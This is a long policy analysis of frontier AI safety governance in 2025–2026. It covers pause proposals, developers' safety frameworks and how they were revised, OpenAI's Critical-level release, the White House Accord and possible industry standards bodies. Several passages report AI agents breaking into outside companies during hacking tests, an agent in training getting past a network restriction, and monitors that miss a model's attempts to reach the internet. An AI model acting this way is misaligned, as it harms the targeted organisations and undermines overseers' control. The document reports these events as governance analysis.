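Opponents also ask why China would stop. Freedom Bunker makes the point sarcastically, but Amodei takes the concern seriously. He says American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months, and he rejects a complete pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

The objection is stronger for longer halts. Lifland's median estimate is that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of most white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, which is less than the lead Amodei describes. A two-year halt would exceed that lead. Overhang also strengthens the objection, because a Chinese developer that stole the stored-up research could use it while American companies remained bound by the limit.

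According to thezvi's summary, Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow it down. He supports export controls on AI chips and also wants the two countries to coordinate on safety.

Lifland agrees that the American lead is too short for a long halt, but he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary, because he thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. People who think 90 days of study will usually be enough can support a national law and seek China's agreement later, but those who expect the problem to take ten years need that agreement or have to accept a much greater risk.

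### The case for stopping altogether

Other critics think all of these limits are far too weak. Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and believes the driver has to stop the car. He had thought Amodei was proposing to slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, but revised the second figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

He imagines that six more generations of Claude might reach a dangerous level of ability. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would probably be shorter, since people and older models could continue the research during each wait.

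Lifland also wants a pause, but with a plan for ending it. The United States would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Davidmanheim would stop all training until there are agreed rules.

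A complete halt avoids some of the problems with capability limits. It doesn't need a trigger value, and a developer can't get around it by manipulating a score. If it covers research as well as training, it also leaves less of an overhang. But someone would still have to check that no company was training in secret, and the halt would need a condition for lifting it. Lifland's overall goal is to prevent existentially dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to build them safely, and that condition is at least as hard to test as Pachocki's milestone.

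Amodei rejects a pause for two reasons besides China: he thinks AI will bring great benefits, for instance in medicine, and he believes developers can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain his confidence or say whether he would support a pause that included every country. If he would, the obstacle is getting everyone to join. Otherwise, he disagrees with Häggström about how dangerous the next models are, which no common rule would resolve.

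## Whether developers' own procedures held when caution became costly

Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely leaves the decision to the company's judgement at the time. Developers wrote their safety frameworks to settle such questions before they had both a dangerous model and a launch date. If they follow those rules even when doing so hurts their business, a common floor could do a lot of good just by requiring every developer to have some. If they rewrite the rules instead, that requirement would do much less good.

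### What twelve frameworks promise

METR's December 2025 count seems to be the most recent, and Anterola and colleagues still relied on it in July 2026. METR found that all twelve frameworks include accountability mechanisms, such as oversight by a board or an outside party, but that fewer include promises to halt release or development. Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42) give conditions for halting both. Amazon, Naver and xAI give them only for release, Magic and NVIDIA only for development, and Cohere for neither.

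A count like this records that a promise exists, but not how firm it is. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI tried to measure firmness too. They drew 65 weighted criteria from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and finance, then scored all twelve frameworks on each one from 0 to 100 per cent. A company that wrote "we will" scored higher than one that wrote "we may consider".

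| | Overall | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| Best existing practice on every criterion | 54% | 54% | 75% |

The totals are low partly because the standard is deliberately demanding, but that is less able to explain the gap shown in the last row. There, a hypothetical company that matched the best practice already adopted by any of the twelve on each criterion scores three times the median.

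The twelve frameworks score highest on describing how the company decides whether to proceed with a model, with ten scoring at least 50 per cent. But all twelve score below 25 per cent on defining tolerable risk in terms an outsider could verify, and seven score zero on internal audit. A typical framework therefore specifies who will make the decision but contains very little about what evidence would require them not to proceed.

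These scores are for documents, so a company with careful habits and a thin framework does badly, and one that sets a capability threshold far too high can still get credit for having a threshold. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24 per cent, although readers can check the published reasoning behind each score for favouritism.

Two companies revised their frameworks during Stelling and colleagues' study, and both weakened some commitments without a clear justification. Google DeepMind had written that it "will" update its safety cases in response to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. In the new version, it wrote that it "may" update them if it considers this necessary. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it "may" do so.

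xAI's draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them, and the final framework of August 2025 left the thresholds out. xAI had released the model without a model card, the usual document for test results, despite committing to share its evaluation results. None of this proves that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had passed them. It might have decided they were badly chosen. But it published no log of its reasons, so an outsider can't tell a correction from a retreat.

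### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, the company with the highest score, has since removed the strongest promise in its framework. It had described version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic organised those measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Once a model reached a given threshold, the company had to have the matching level in place or stop.

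The pledge led Anthropic to build filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. It switched them on in May 2025 to meet ASL-3, which is mainly about chemical and biological weapons. In a post looking back on the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it managed this alone and "at reasonable costs". This is the company's own assessment, but the filters exist, and some rivals have since introduced similar ones.

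Anthropic also kept adjusting the text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, now at version 3.4. The policy's changelog and the company's page of updates, Anthropic (2026), give examples.

| Date | Earlier requirement | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Evaluate models every three months (the latest round had finished three days late) | Every six months |
| March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Reconsider the thresholds whenever safeguards move up a level |
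| May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers insiders, except highly sophisticated ones working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Pause without adequate safeguards | Pause only in certain competitive situations |
| July 2026 | Show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance | Show them to at least 200 employees |

Each change came with a reason, and some of the reasons are good. Anthropic found that the three-month schedule made its teams rush tests. It narrowed the insider rule in the month ASL-3 took effect, arguing that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that theft by a few employees would hardly affect that danger. Other revisions strengthened oversight. In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that helps oversee the company, gained the power to demand an outside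 review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

Still, four of the five changes in the table loosened a requirement that had become awkward or soon would. The March 2025 change, which mattered most later on, let Anthropic reach ASL-3 without having worked out how to test for ASL-4. By February 2026, the higher levels were still largely undefined.

By then the company's models were also getting close to its next thresholds. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later.

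### The reason Anthropic gave

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, those others would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore now separates what it will do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a summary by the research institute GovAI, notes that security at RAND's Level 4 is now one of those recommendations, and that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had.

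The accompanying post gives two further reasons. The first is that thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. The models passed the quick biological tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that it was high either. The second is that the political climate had turned against regulation, so the government help Anthropic had counted on for the higher levels had not come.

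Ambiguity alone did not require Anthropic to drop the pledge, since it could have clarified the thresholds instead. The division into two lists only makes sense as a response to rivals. Anthropic gave the press a similar explanation. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes its statement to Business Insider, which cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive says it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Companies rarely say so openly that they changed their rules because caution put them at a disadvantage.

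Anthropic's argument has some force. If the developers who carried on were much more careless than the one that stopped, the pause might make the world more dangerous. But according to the policy itself, this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic released itself from the pledge before the pledge had required it to pause, so nobody found out whether the company would have kept it.

Anthropic says it considered defining the higher levels so that they would be easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the policy's spirit. This less honest approach would have kept the pledge's wording but removed its substance, and few outsiders would have noticed. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's long public explanation for version 3.0 with the unannounced edits at other companies.

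Some people still felt misled. A commenter on the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance and that he should hold the company to account. The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders consider the commitments broken and that some now discount every developer's promises.

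### When Anthropic would still wait

An appendix to version 3.0 describes three situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could do or greatly speed up the work of a top research team. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it can too. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

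Suppose Anthropic finishes a model of this kind while OpenAI is two months behind with strong safeguards and another company is three months behind with weak ones. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic has close competitors. The second does not apply because one of them has weak safeguards. The third requires no delay. The appendix therefore does not require Anthropic to wait, although a rule would be most useful in a close race like this.

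Anthropic added in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in other cases, and by July the policy stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in those cases. This wording indicates the company's intentions, but Anthropic could strongly consider a pause, decide against it and still fully comply with the policy.

Anthropic's second promise, to delay, would apply again if a common floor made every leading developer contain the risk. A floor that only made them publish frameworks would not restore it, because under the appendix the promise depends on whether competitors can argue that their models are safe.

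Anthropic replaced the pledge with mostly procedural measures. It must publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments", and risk reports every three to six months. The rules for outside reviewers are stricter than anything in the White House Accord. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial stake in Anthropic, individual reviewers may not have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff, and they can publish anything except confidential details. The public may well learn more about Anthropic's risks than before, while having less assurance that the company will stop.

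### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

OpenAI wrote its exception in advance. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has a *marginal-risk clause* for the case in which another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, provided that it

- has rigorously confirmed that this has happened
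- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

If OpenAI's filter stopped 95 per cent of expert attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival released an equally capable model whose filter stopped 60 per cent, the clause could let OpenAI go down to 65 per cent. A third company with the same clause could go down to 61. Neither would be allowed to fall to the rival's level, so the clause can't start a race to the bottom by itself. But the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone, and if its filter dropped to 40 per cent, the others could lower theirs to just above that.

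The condition about overall risk is easiest to satisfy when the clause applies, although it looks like the strongest restraint. Once attackers can use the rival's model, a weaker filter at OpenAI gives them little they couldn't already get, unless OpenAI's model is better or easier to obtain. OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

The duty to announce any change does give outsiders something to check. It would be worse for a company to promise never to relax its safeguards and then quietly relax them under pressure. Stelling and colleagues worry more about the combined effect, since several companies measure their risk against competitors and could all weaken their standards together. The concern about rivals is widespread. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's view that its framework protects society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection,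 although that statement doesn't release Google from any of its commitments.

Even if OpenAI never uses the clause, it affects what a common floor would achieve. If the floor required only testing and disclosure, a rival could comply by testing its model and publishing the results, then release the model with a poor filter. That release would meet the first condition for OpenAI to relax its own safeguards. A floor that set a fixed level of safeguards would prevent this for every developer that complied.

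### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

In September 2026 OpenAI became the first company to release a model that it had placed at the top of its own scale for cyber risk. That level, called Critical in OpenAI's framework, is for models that can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. METR quotes a stricter rule for Critical models, which requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". Under the framework's entry for Critical cyber capability, OpenAI must also halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

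OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and reports by Reuters and Axios from August and September allow a comparison with what the company did.

| What the framework asks for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Safeguards during development | On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls |
| A halt until it has specified adequate safeguards | It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, then named Astra as Critical on 1 September |
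| Sufficiently low risk before release | It began the release on 3 September with a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and kept the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers |

On this record, OpenAI broadly followed its framework. It acted on a suspicion without waiting for proof, as it had with GPT-5. It also gave up some sales, since security companies would presumably pay for the abilities it withheld.

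The framework allowed OpenAI to release a Critical model once it had reduced the risk sufficiently, and OpenAI decided what was sufficient. The release began 27 days after OpenAI's first warning. That may have been enough time if its engineers had been preparing for months, but the framework describes Critical capabilities as a new kind of threat with "no ready precedent", which might take longer to contain. No outsider had to agree that the work was complete. According to Stelling and colleagues, an internal safety group advises on such decisions, but the leadership can decide without it. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

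The rule for Critical models therefore affected how OpenAI released Astra and probably delayed some of its work. It's much less clear that the rule could have stopped a release that OpenAI wanted.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic several times accepted delays that no common floor required.

| Step | How long | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
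| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning on its latest models (announced 18 August) | Two weeks; longer for its largest run | xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, but Anthropic also paused some riskier training |
| OpenAI pauses other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools (late September) | Until it is confident in additional safeguards | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September |
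| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | No new date announced at the time | Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model (announced 30 November) | At least six weeks, to January | Free to train throughout |

A July incident best explains the August pause. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The framework's rule about safeguards during development gave OpenAI a reason to restrict work on Astra, but that rule had been in place since April 2025, and the controls became stricter only after the attack.

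The late September pause also followed incidents, but accounts differ on which. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network restriction and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI reacted to something its models had done, and no known capability threshold was involved.

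The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to assign to one cause. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns and that the company wanted to balance the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour. Internal tests had caught the problem before release, which counts in favour of procedures. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. A business that gives an agent access to its accounts wants the agent to follow its instructions, and OpenAI could lose customers or be sued if the agent doesn't. The case resembles that of the chemical plants that prevented explosions better than fumes, because OpenAI would also bear much of the harm itself.

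Outside pressure was strong throughout these months. KTVU lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all disclosed between July and September. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. Google's Gemini had hacked into three companies in May. Google's own procedures did not lead to disclosure over the next four months, and the company disclosed the break-ins only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had inquired.

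### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay of pretraining is the best evidence that a developer will accept a setback without an accident to prompt it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment for its next generation of models than it had at the time, and that no incident or credible suspicion of one had led to the decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

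The written policy doesn't explain the decision. American developers were so close together that Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that no competitor was near. It would also need strong evidence that every such competitor had contained its risks, but Amodei was then calling for a law because he thought the industry needed one. The delay, which paused part of the company's work nine months after it dropped the pledge, seems to fall under the sentence about pauses that Anthropic would "strongly consider".

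Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety work, in addition to the dozens already reassigned. The delay itself may set the company back less than it appears to. Lifland estimates the setback at two to three days.

Commercial interest is another possible explanation. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, eleven days before the announcement, in the largest flotation on record. WPXI reported that the shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day, to $106.45. That is about twice the figure Tech Trenches reported, and it agrees with the closing price and dollar gain in the same story. Because of the index funds' purchases, the rise can't show that investors liked the delay, but it does suggest they weren't alarmed.

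Pressure and persuasion probably mattered as well. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Amodei was also asking Congress to slow all developers down, and he presents the company's voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". His request is more convincing if his own company has already slowed down. This doesn't make the delay insincere, and it is at least consistent with his claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

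### What rivals can rely on

The record shows that developers sometimes accept burdens without being forced to. Anthropic built its ASL-3 filters because its policy required them, and both companies later stopped work that they could have continued. But the most burdensome steps of 2026 mostly followed incidents or leadership decisions, and when a written rule threatened to become very burdensome, Anthropic changed the rule first.

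Counting broken promises would miss this. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose each revision, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but this covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could find that every step in February 2026 was correct. The selection problem that Downs and colleagues found in treaties therefore also arises within a single company. It arises with less delay there, because a developer that wants easier terms only has to persuade its own board, while a government must renegotiate with other governments.

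A common floor depends most on whether competitors can rely on the rule. Suppose Google is deciding in March whether to spend eight weeks on a filter. OpenAI's framework promises that it would do the same, but OpenAI could revise the framework in April. Google then has to guess whether OpenAI will keep its promise once a competing product is ready. A voluntary pause gives Google even less to go on, because it can't know whether there will be another. A revisable promise or a voluntary pause may protect the public for a while, but neither removes much of the competitive disadvantage for the next developer that wants to be careful.

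Publishing revisions exposes developers to some public pressure. Anthropic had to defend its change in public for weeks, whereas xAI and Google gave little explanation and seem to have attracted less criticism. A floor could increase that pressure without setting any safeguard level, by requiring notice before a weaker framework takes effect. With six months' notice, Anthropic's old pledge would have stayed in force until late August 2026. It would still have applied when the company released Claude Mythos Preview in April, and outsiders might have learned whether Anthropic would keep it.

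## Whether process floors grow into substantive ones or take their place

Developers may rewrite their own rules when caution becomes expensive, but a process floor could still be worth having as a first step. Supporters and critics disagree about whether it leads to substantive safeguards or takes their place.

Supporters of process floors expect them to grow into substantive ones. If every developer has to test for biological risk, each will hire biologists and find out which tests work. Regulators who read the results for a few years will learn what a good filter can do, and can then require every developer to have one. By then the auditors, officials and common tests will exist. Amodei's views moved this way, from backing disclosure laws in 2025 to asking in 2026 for a power to block models.

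Critics expect a process floor to replace substantive limits. A legislator who has voted for an AI safety law can tell voters that the problem is being handled, and a company can answer every concern by pointing to its audits. After the White House Accord was signed, Mark Zuckerberg posted that it should "give people more confidence" that each lab's technology would work as intended, The Western Journal reports. The Accord's auditors had not yet examined anything. If people are reassured by audits that don't measure companies against a fixed level, there will be less pressure for a real limit.

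Both sides expect more audits and reports at first, so counting them can't show which side is right. What the parties do once the evidence is good enough to set a required level is more informative. Security for model weights is already close to that point, since experts largely agree on what RAND's SL2 requires. If process floors grow into substantive ones, the next revision of one should include something like SL2. If they take the place of substantive limits, the parties will add another review and leave the level to each developer. They may also cite the existing floor as a reason to reject limits, or forbid anyone else to go beyond it.

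### Ozone and climate

In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention to protect the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. The Convention committed governments to do research and share information, but did not limit any chemical.

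The Montreal Protocol set the limits in September 1987. Industrialised countries agreed to hold their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels, cut it by a fifth from mid-1993 and halve it from mid-1998, with slightly looser limits on production. In 1990 they agreed to phase the chemicals out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought that forward to 1996.

This is the supporters' favourite kind of example, but governments can't have learned much from the Convention's procedures, because it entered into force only in September 1988, a year after they had agreed on the limits. A resolution passed at the Vienna conference probably mattered more. Governments failed to agree on limits there, so the resolution called for a protocol on CFCs, if possible by 1987.

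The climate convention of 1992 also began with procedures. Countries had to report their emissions, and industrialised countries had a non-binding aim of returning theirs to 1990 levels by 2000. At a review in 1995, governments decided that this aim was inadequate. Under the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, industrialised countries accepted binding targets for 2008 to 2012 that averaged about 5 per cent below 1990 levels.

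The climate convention also led to emissions limits, in the Kyoto Protocol, but they didn't last. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that set no limits for developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target. It has to submit a new target every five years and report on its progress, but it has no legal duty to meet the target. By 2023, global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60 per cent above their 1990 level.

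This history supports critics less than it seems to, because the procedures of 1992 didn't prevent limits from being adopted later. Procedures replaced those limits once the limits had become expensive and large competitors remained outside them. Anthropic's pledge to pause gave way to procedures in similar circumstances.

| | Ozone | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to change | A few chemical companies; DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs | Almost every business and household | A handful of developers |
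| Substitutes | Cheap ones for spray cans; DuPont expected others within about five years if regulation created a market | Few; fossil fuels supplied about four-fifths of the world's energy | Workable defences against theft and some misuse; none yet for models that build their successors |
| Cost of staying outside | No trade in CFCs with members | None under Kyoto | Developers that break EU law can lose access to its market; no cost under the Accord |
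| Date for agreeing on limits | 1987 | 1997, set at the 1995 review | None |

AI resembles the ozone case in its small number of producers. The row on substitutes suggests that different limits will fare differently. A company that already has a good filter loses little if everyone must have one, and may gain if its rivals have to catch up, much as DuPont could hope to sell its replacements for CFCs. Self-improving models have no such substitute, and Chinese developers could stay outside a limit on them, as large emitters stayed outside Kyoto's targets.

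Procedures don't always come first. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thinks the easiest agreement for world leaders to reach would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thinks agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improvement harder still. The ban is substantive, while testing is mainly procedural. The ban is probably easier because it would prohibit almost nothing developers want to do, whereas testing could delay their products and expose their secrets.

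### The direction since 2024

The table lists the main steps in the AI sequence and whether each one added a level of protection or another check.

| Step | Safeguard level | Checks and duties |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | None in common | Published frameworks |
| Veto of California's SB 1047, September 2024 | Lost a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Lost yearly audits |
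| EU Code, July 2025 | Partial, for theft of weights | Reports to the AI Office, outside evaluators |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | None | Penalties for breaking one's own framework |
| New York's amended RAISE Act, 2026 | Lost a ban similar to SB 1047's | A state oversight office |
| Illinois' SB 315, 2026 | None | Compulsory outside evaluation |
| Federal executive order, June 2026 | None | Voluntary early access for the government |
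| Start of EU enforcement, August 2026 | No figure, but the Commission can order a recall | Fines and official evaluations |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | None | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee |
| Paris call, November 2026 | None | Shared evaluation framework |

Europe started with procedures, and a year later its officials gained the power to reject a developer's judgement that its model was safe enough. None of the American steps added a safeguard level, and two removed one that legislators had already passed.

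CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frameworks, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while those closer to industry practice became law. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

Outside evaluation had a less predictable history. According to CSIS, legislators removed it from New York's bill after fierce opposition, and added it to SB 53 in July 2025 but later dropped it. Illinois then made it compulsory. This gives supporters some evidence that a modest law doesn't prevent stronger requirements later, since a third state adopted what two others had given up. But outside evaluation is still a procedural check, and the evaluator in Illinois has no common safeguard level to apply.

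The federal order shows how a proposed limit can turn into a procedure. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, which had reportedly found thousands of software flaws by itself. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House adviser, then spoke of an order under which such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order Trump signed on 2 June only asked companies to give the government early access. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the voluntary review had shrunk from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30.

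Ten days later, CSIS notes, the government used export controls to block anyone who wasn't an American citizen from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. This was a real restriction, but it didn't grow out of a floor. Officials imposed it on Anthropic because a particular model alarmed them, and it didn't bind Anthropic's rivals.

### The deadlines of 3 December

The White House Accord had no dates when the companies signed it. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October. On 3 December the task force and the six signatories met and agreed on four goals with deadlines. The first two columns below follow the White House statement, which Reuters quoted and the Brazilian site TNOnline quoted in more detail in *EUA*.

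| Deadline | What the companies agreed to | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | Who counts as independent, and when the first audit must be finished |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for controls in critical areas, including cyber and biological security | When the controls must work |
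| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" | How high the minimum is, and who sets it |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What follows if it finds a breach |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's reporter as writing that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. The meeting does make one kind of failure easier to see. If a journalist asks Meta on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor and Meta answers "not yet", it will be admitting that it missed a deadline, but it would face no penalty.

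The deadlines are in an awkward order, because companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need any minimum standards. According to TNOnline, the companies stressed the importance of developing standards for auditing these controls, which suggests that adequate ones don't exist yet. An auditor who starts work on 2 January may have little to measure a company against except the company's own description of what its controls should do.

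The "minimum internal standards" are the part that could turn the Accord into a substantive floor. In the earlier example, a monitor misses one in three of a model's attempts to reach the open internet. If Google adopted a standard requiring staff to test the monitor every month, they could record the same poor result each time and still comply. If the standard required the monitor to catch 95 per cent of staged attempts, Google would have to repair it.

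Even that would bind only Google. Meta could set its own minimum at 60 per cent, and its equally poor monitor would pass. The standards would set a common level of protection only if all six companies had to reach the same figure, or if someone else judged whether each company's figure was high enough.

The White House's phrase doesn't settle which of these it means. "Minimum" suggests a level a company could fall below, while "internal" suggests that each company writes its own. The published wording contains no figure and names nobody to approve one, so the standards will probably be procedural or differ between companies. They could still be stronger, because the signatories agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, which has already compared several developers' biological thresholds. For instance, a shared rule that no employee may copy model weights without a second person's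 approval would be a modest but real safeguard.

January will therefore be a fair test of the two predictions. Nobody can expect a number for biological risk by then, but the companies could adopt most of SL2, which is little more than good industry practice. If they don't, scientific uncertainty will be a weak excuse.

Downs suggested that parties who left a gap in an agreement by oversight should be eager to close it. Well before the December meeting, critics had pointed out that the Accord didn't define an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the loophole "giant", although her company sells AI assurance and would benefit from strict rules on who may provide it. The companies then set a date for hiring auditors, but the reported terms still don't define independence. Two months is a short time, so this is only weak evidence that they left the word vague on purpose.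 The evidence will be stronger if the auditing standards also leave it vague.

The task force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the report is due 120 days after the 4 October announcement, which is 1 February 2027, the day after the standards are due. The government could use the report to say early on whether it finds the standards adequate.

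### A standards body modelled on FINRA

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded largely by the fees they pay. Nearly every broker that deals with the public has to join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it and has to approve most of its rules.

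Some of those rules are procedural, such as the duty to keep written procedures for supervising staff. Others set a required level, such as the rule that a customer who borrows to buy shares must generally keep a stake of at least 25 per cent of the shares' value. If someone holds $10,000 of shares and owes the broker $7,000, the stake is 30 per cent. If the shares fall to $9,000, the stake drops to about 22 per cent, and the customer has to add money or the broker has to sell. A broker that left the loan as it was would be in breach, even if its written procedures were good.

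An industry body can therefore enforce substantive rules, but FINRA's history doesn't show that such a body will grow out of a voluntary agreement. Congress authorised the first one for brokers in 1938, nine years after the stock market crash and four years after it created the SEC. The Frontier Model Forum can't force a developer to join or fine one that breaks a rule. An AI body modelled closely on FINRA would need a law to give it those powers and a government agency to supervise it.

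Government supervision could also ease the competition law problem. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to commission rates that brokers had fixed among themselves, because Congress had authorized the SEC to supervise those rates. If a statute gave an agency similar authority over AI safety, rivals might be able to agree on a safeguard level, or even a halt, without fear of an antitrust lawsuit.

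The same case shows the danger, because brokers fixed their commissions at investors' expense from 1792 until the SEC ended the practice in 1975. Developers could similarly use a common safety standard to keep out a new competitor, or settle on a level that the least careful member already meets. Much would depend on whether the supervising agency could raise the level against the members' wishes or could only approve or reject their proposals.

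### Federal bills and stricter state laws

A federal law could bind every American developer, but it could also stop states from requiring more, which is called *preemption*. If Congress passed a purely procedural floor that overrode stricter state laws, that floor would legally replace substantive ones, whatever its effect on public opinion.

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that came close to this. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page Great American AI Act would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a safety group that thought the draft did too little about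 the dangers of advanced AI.

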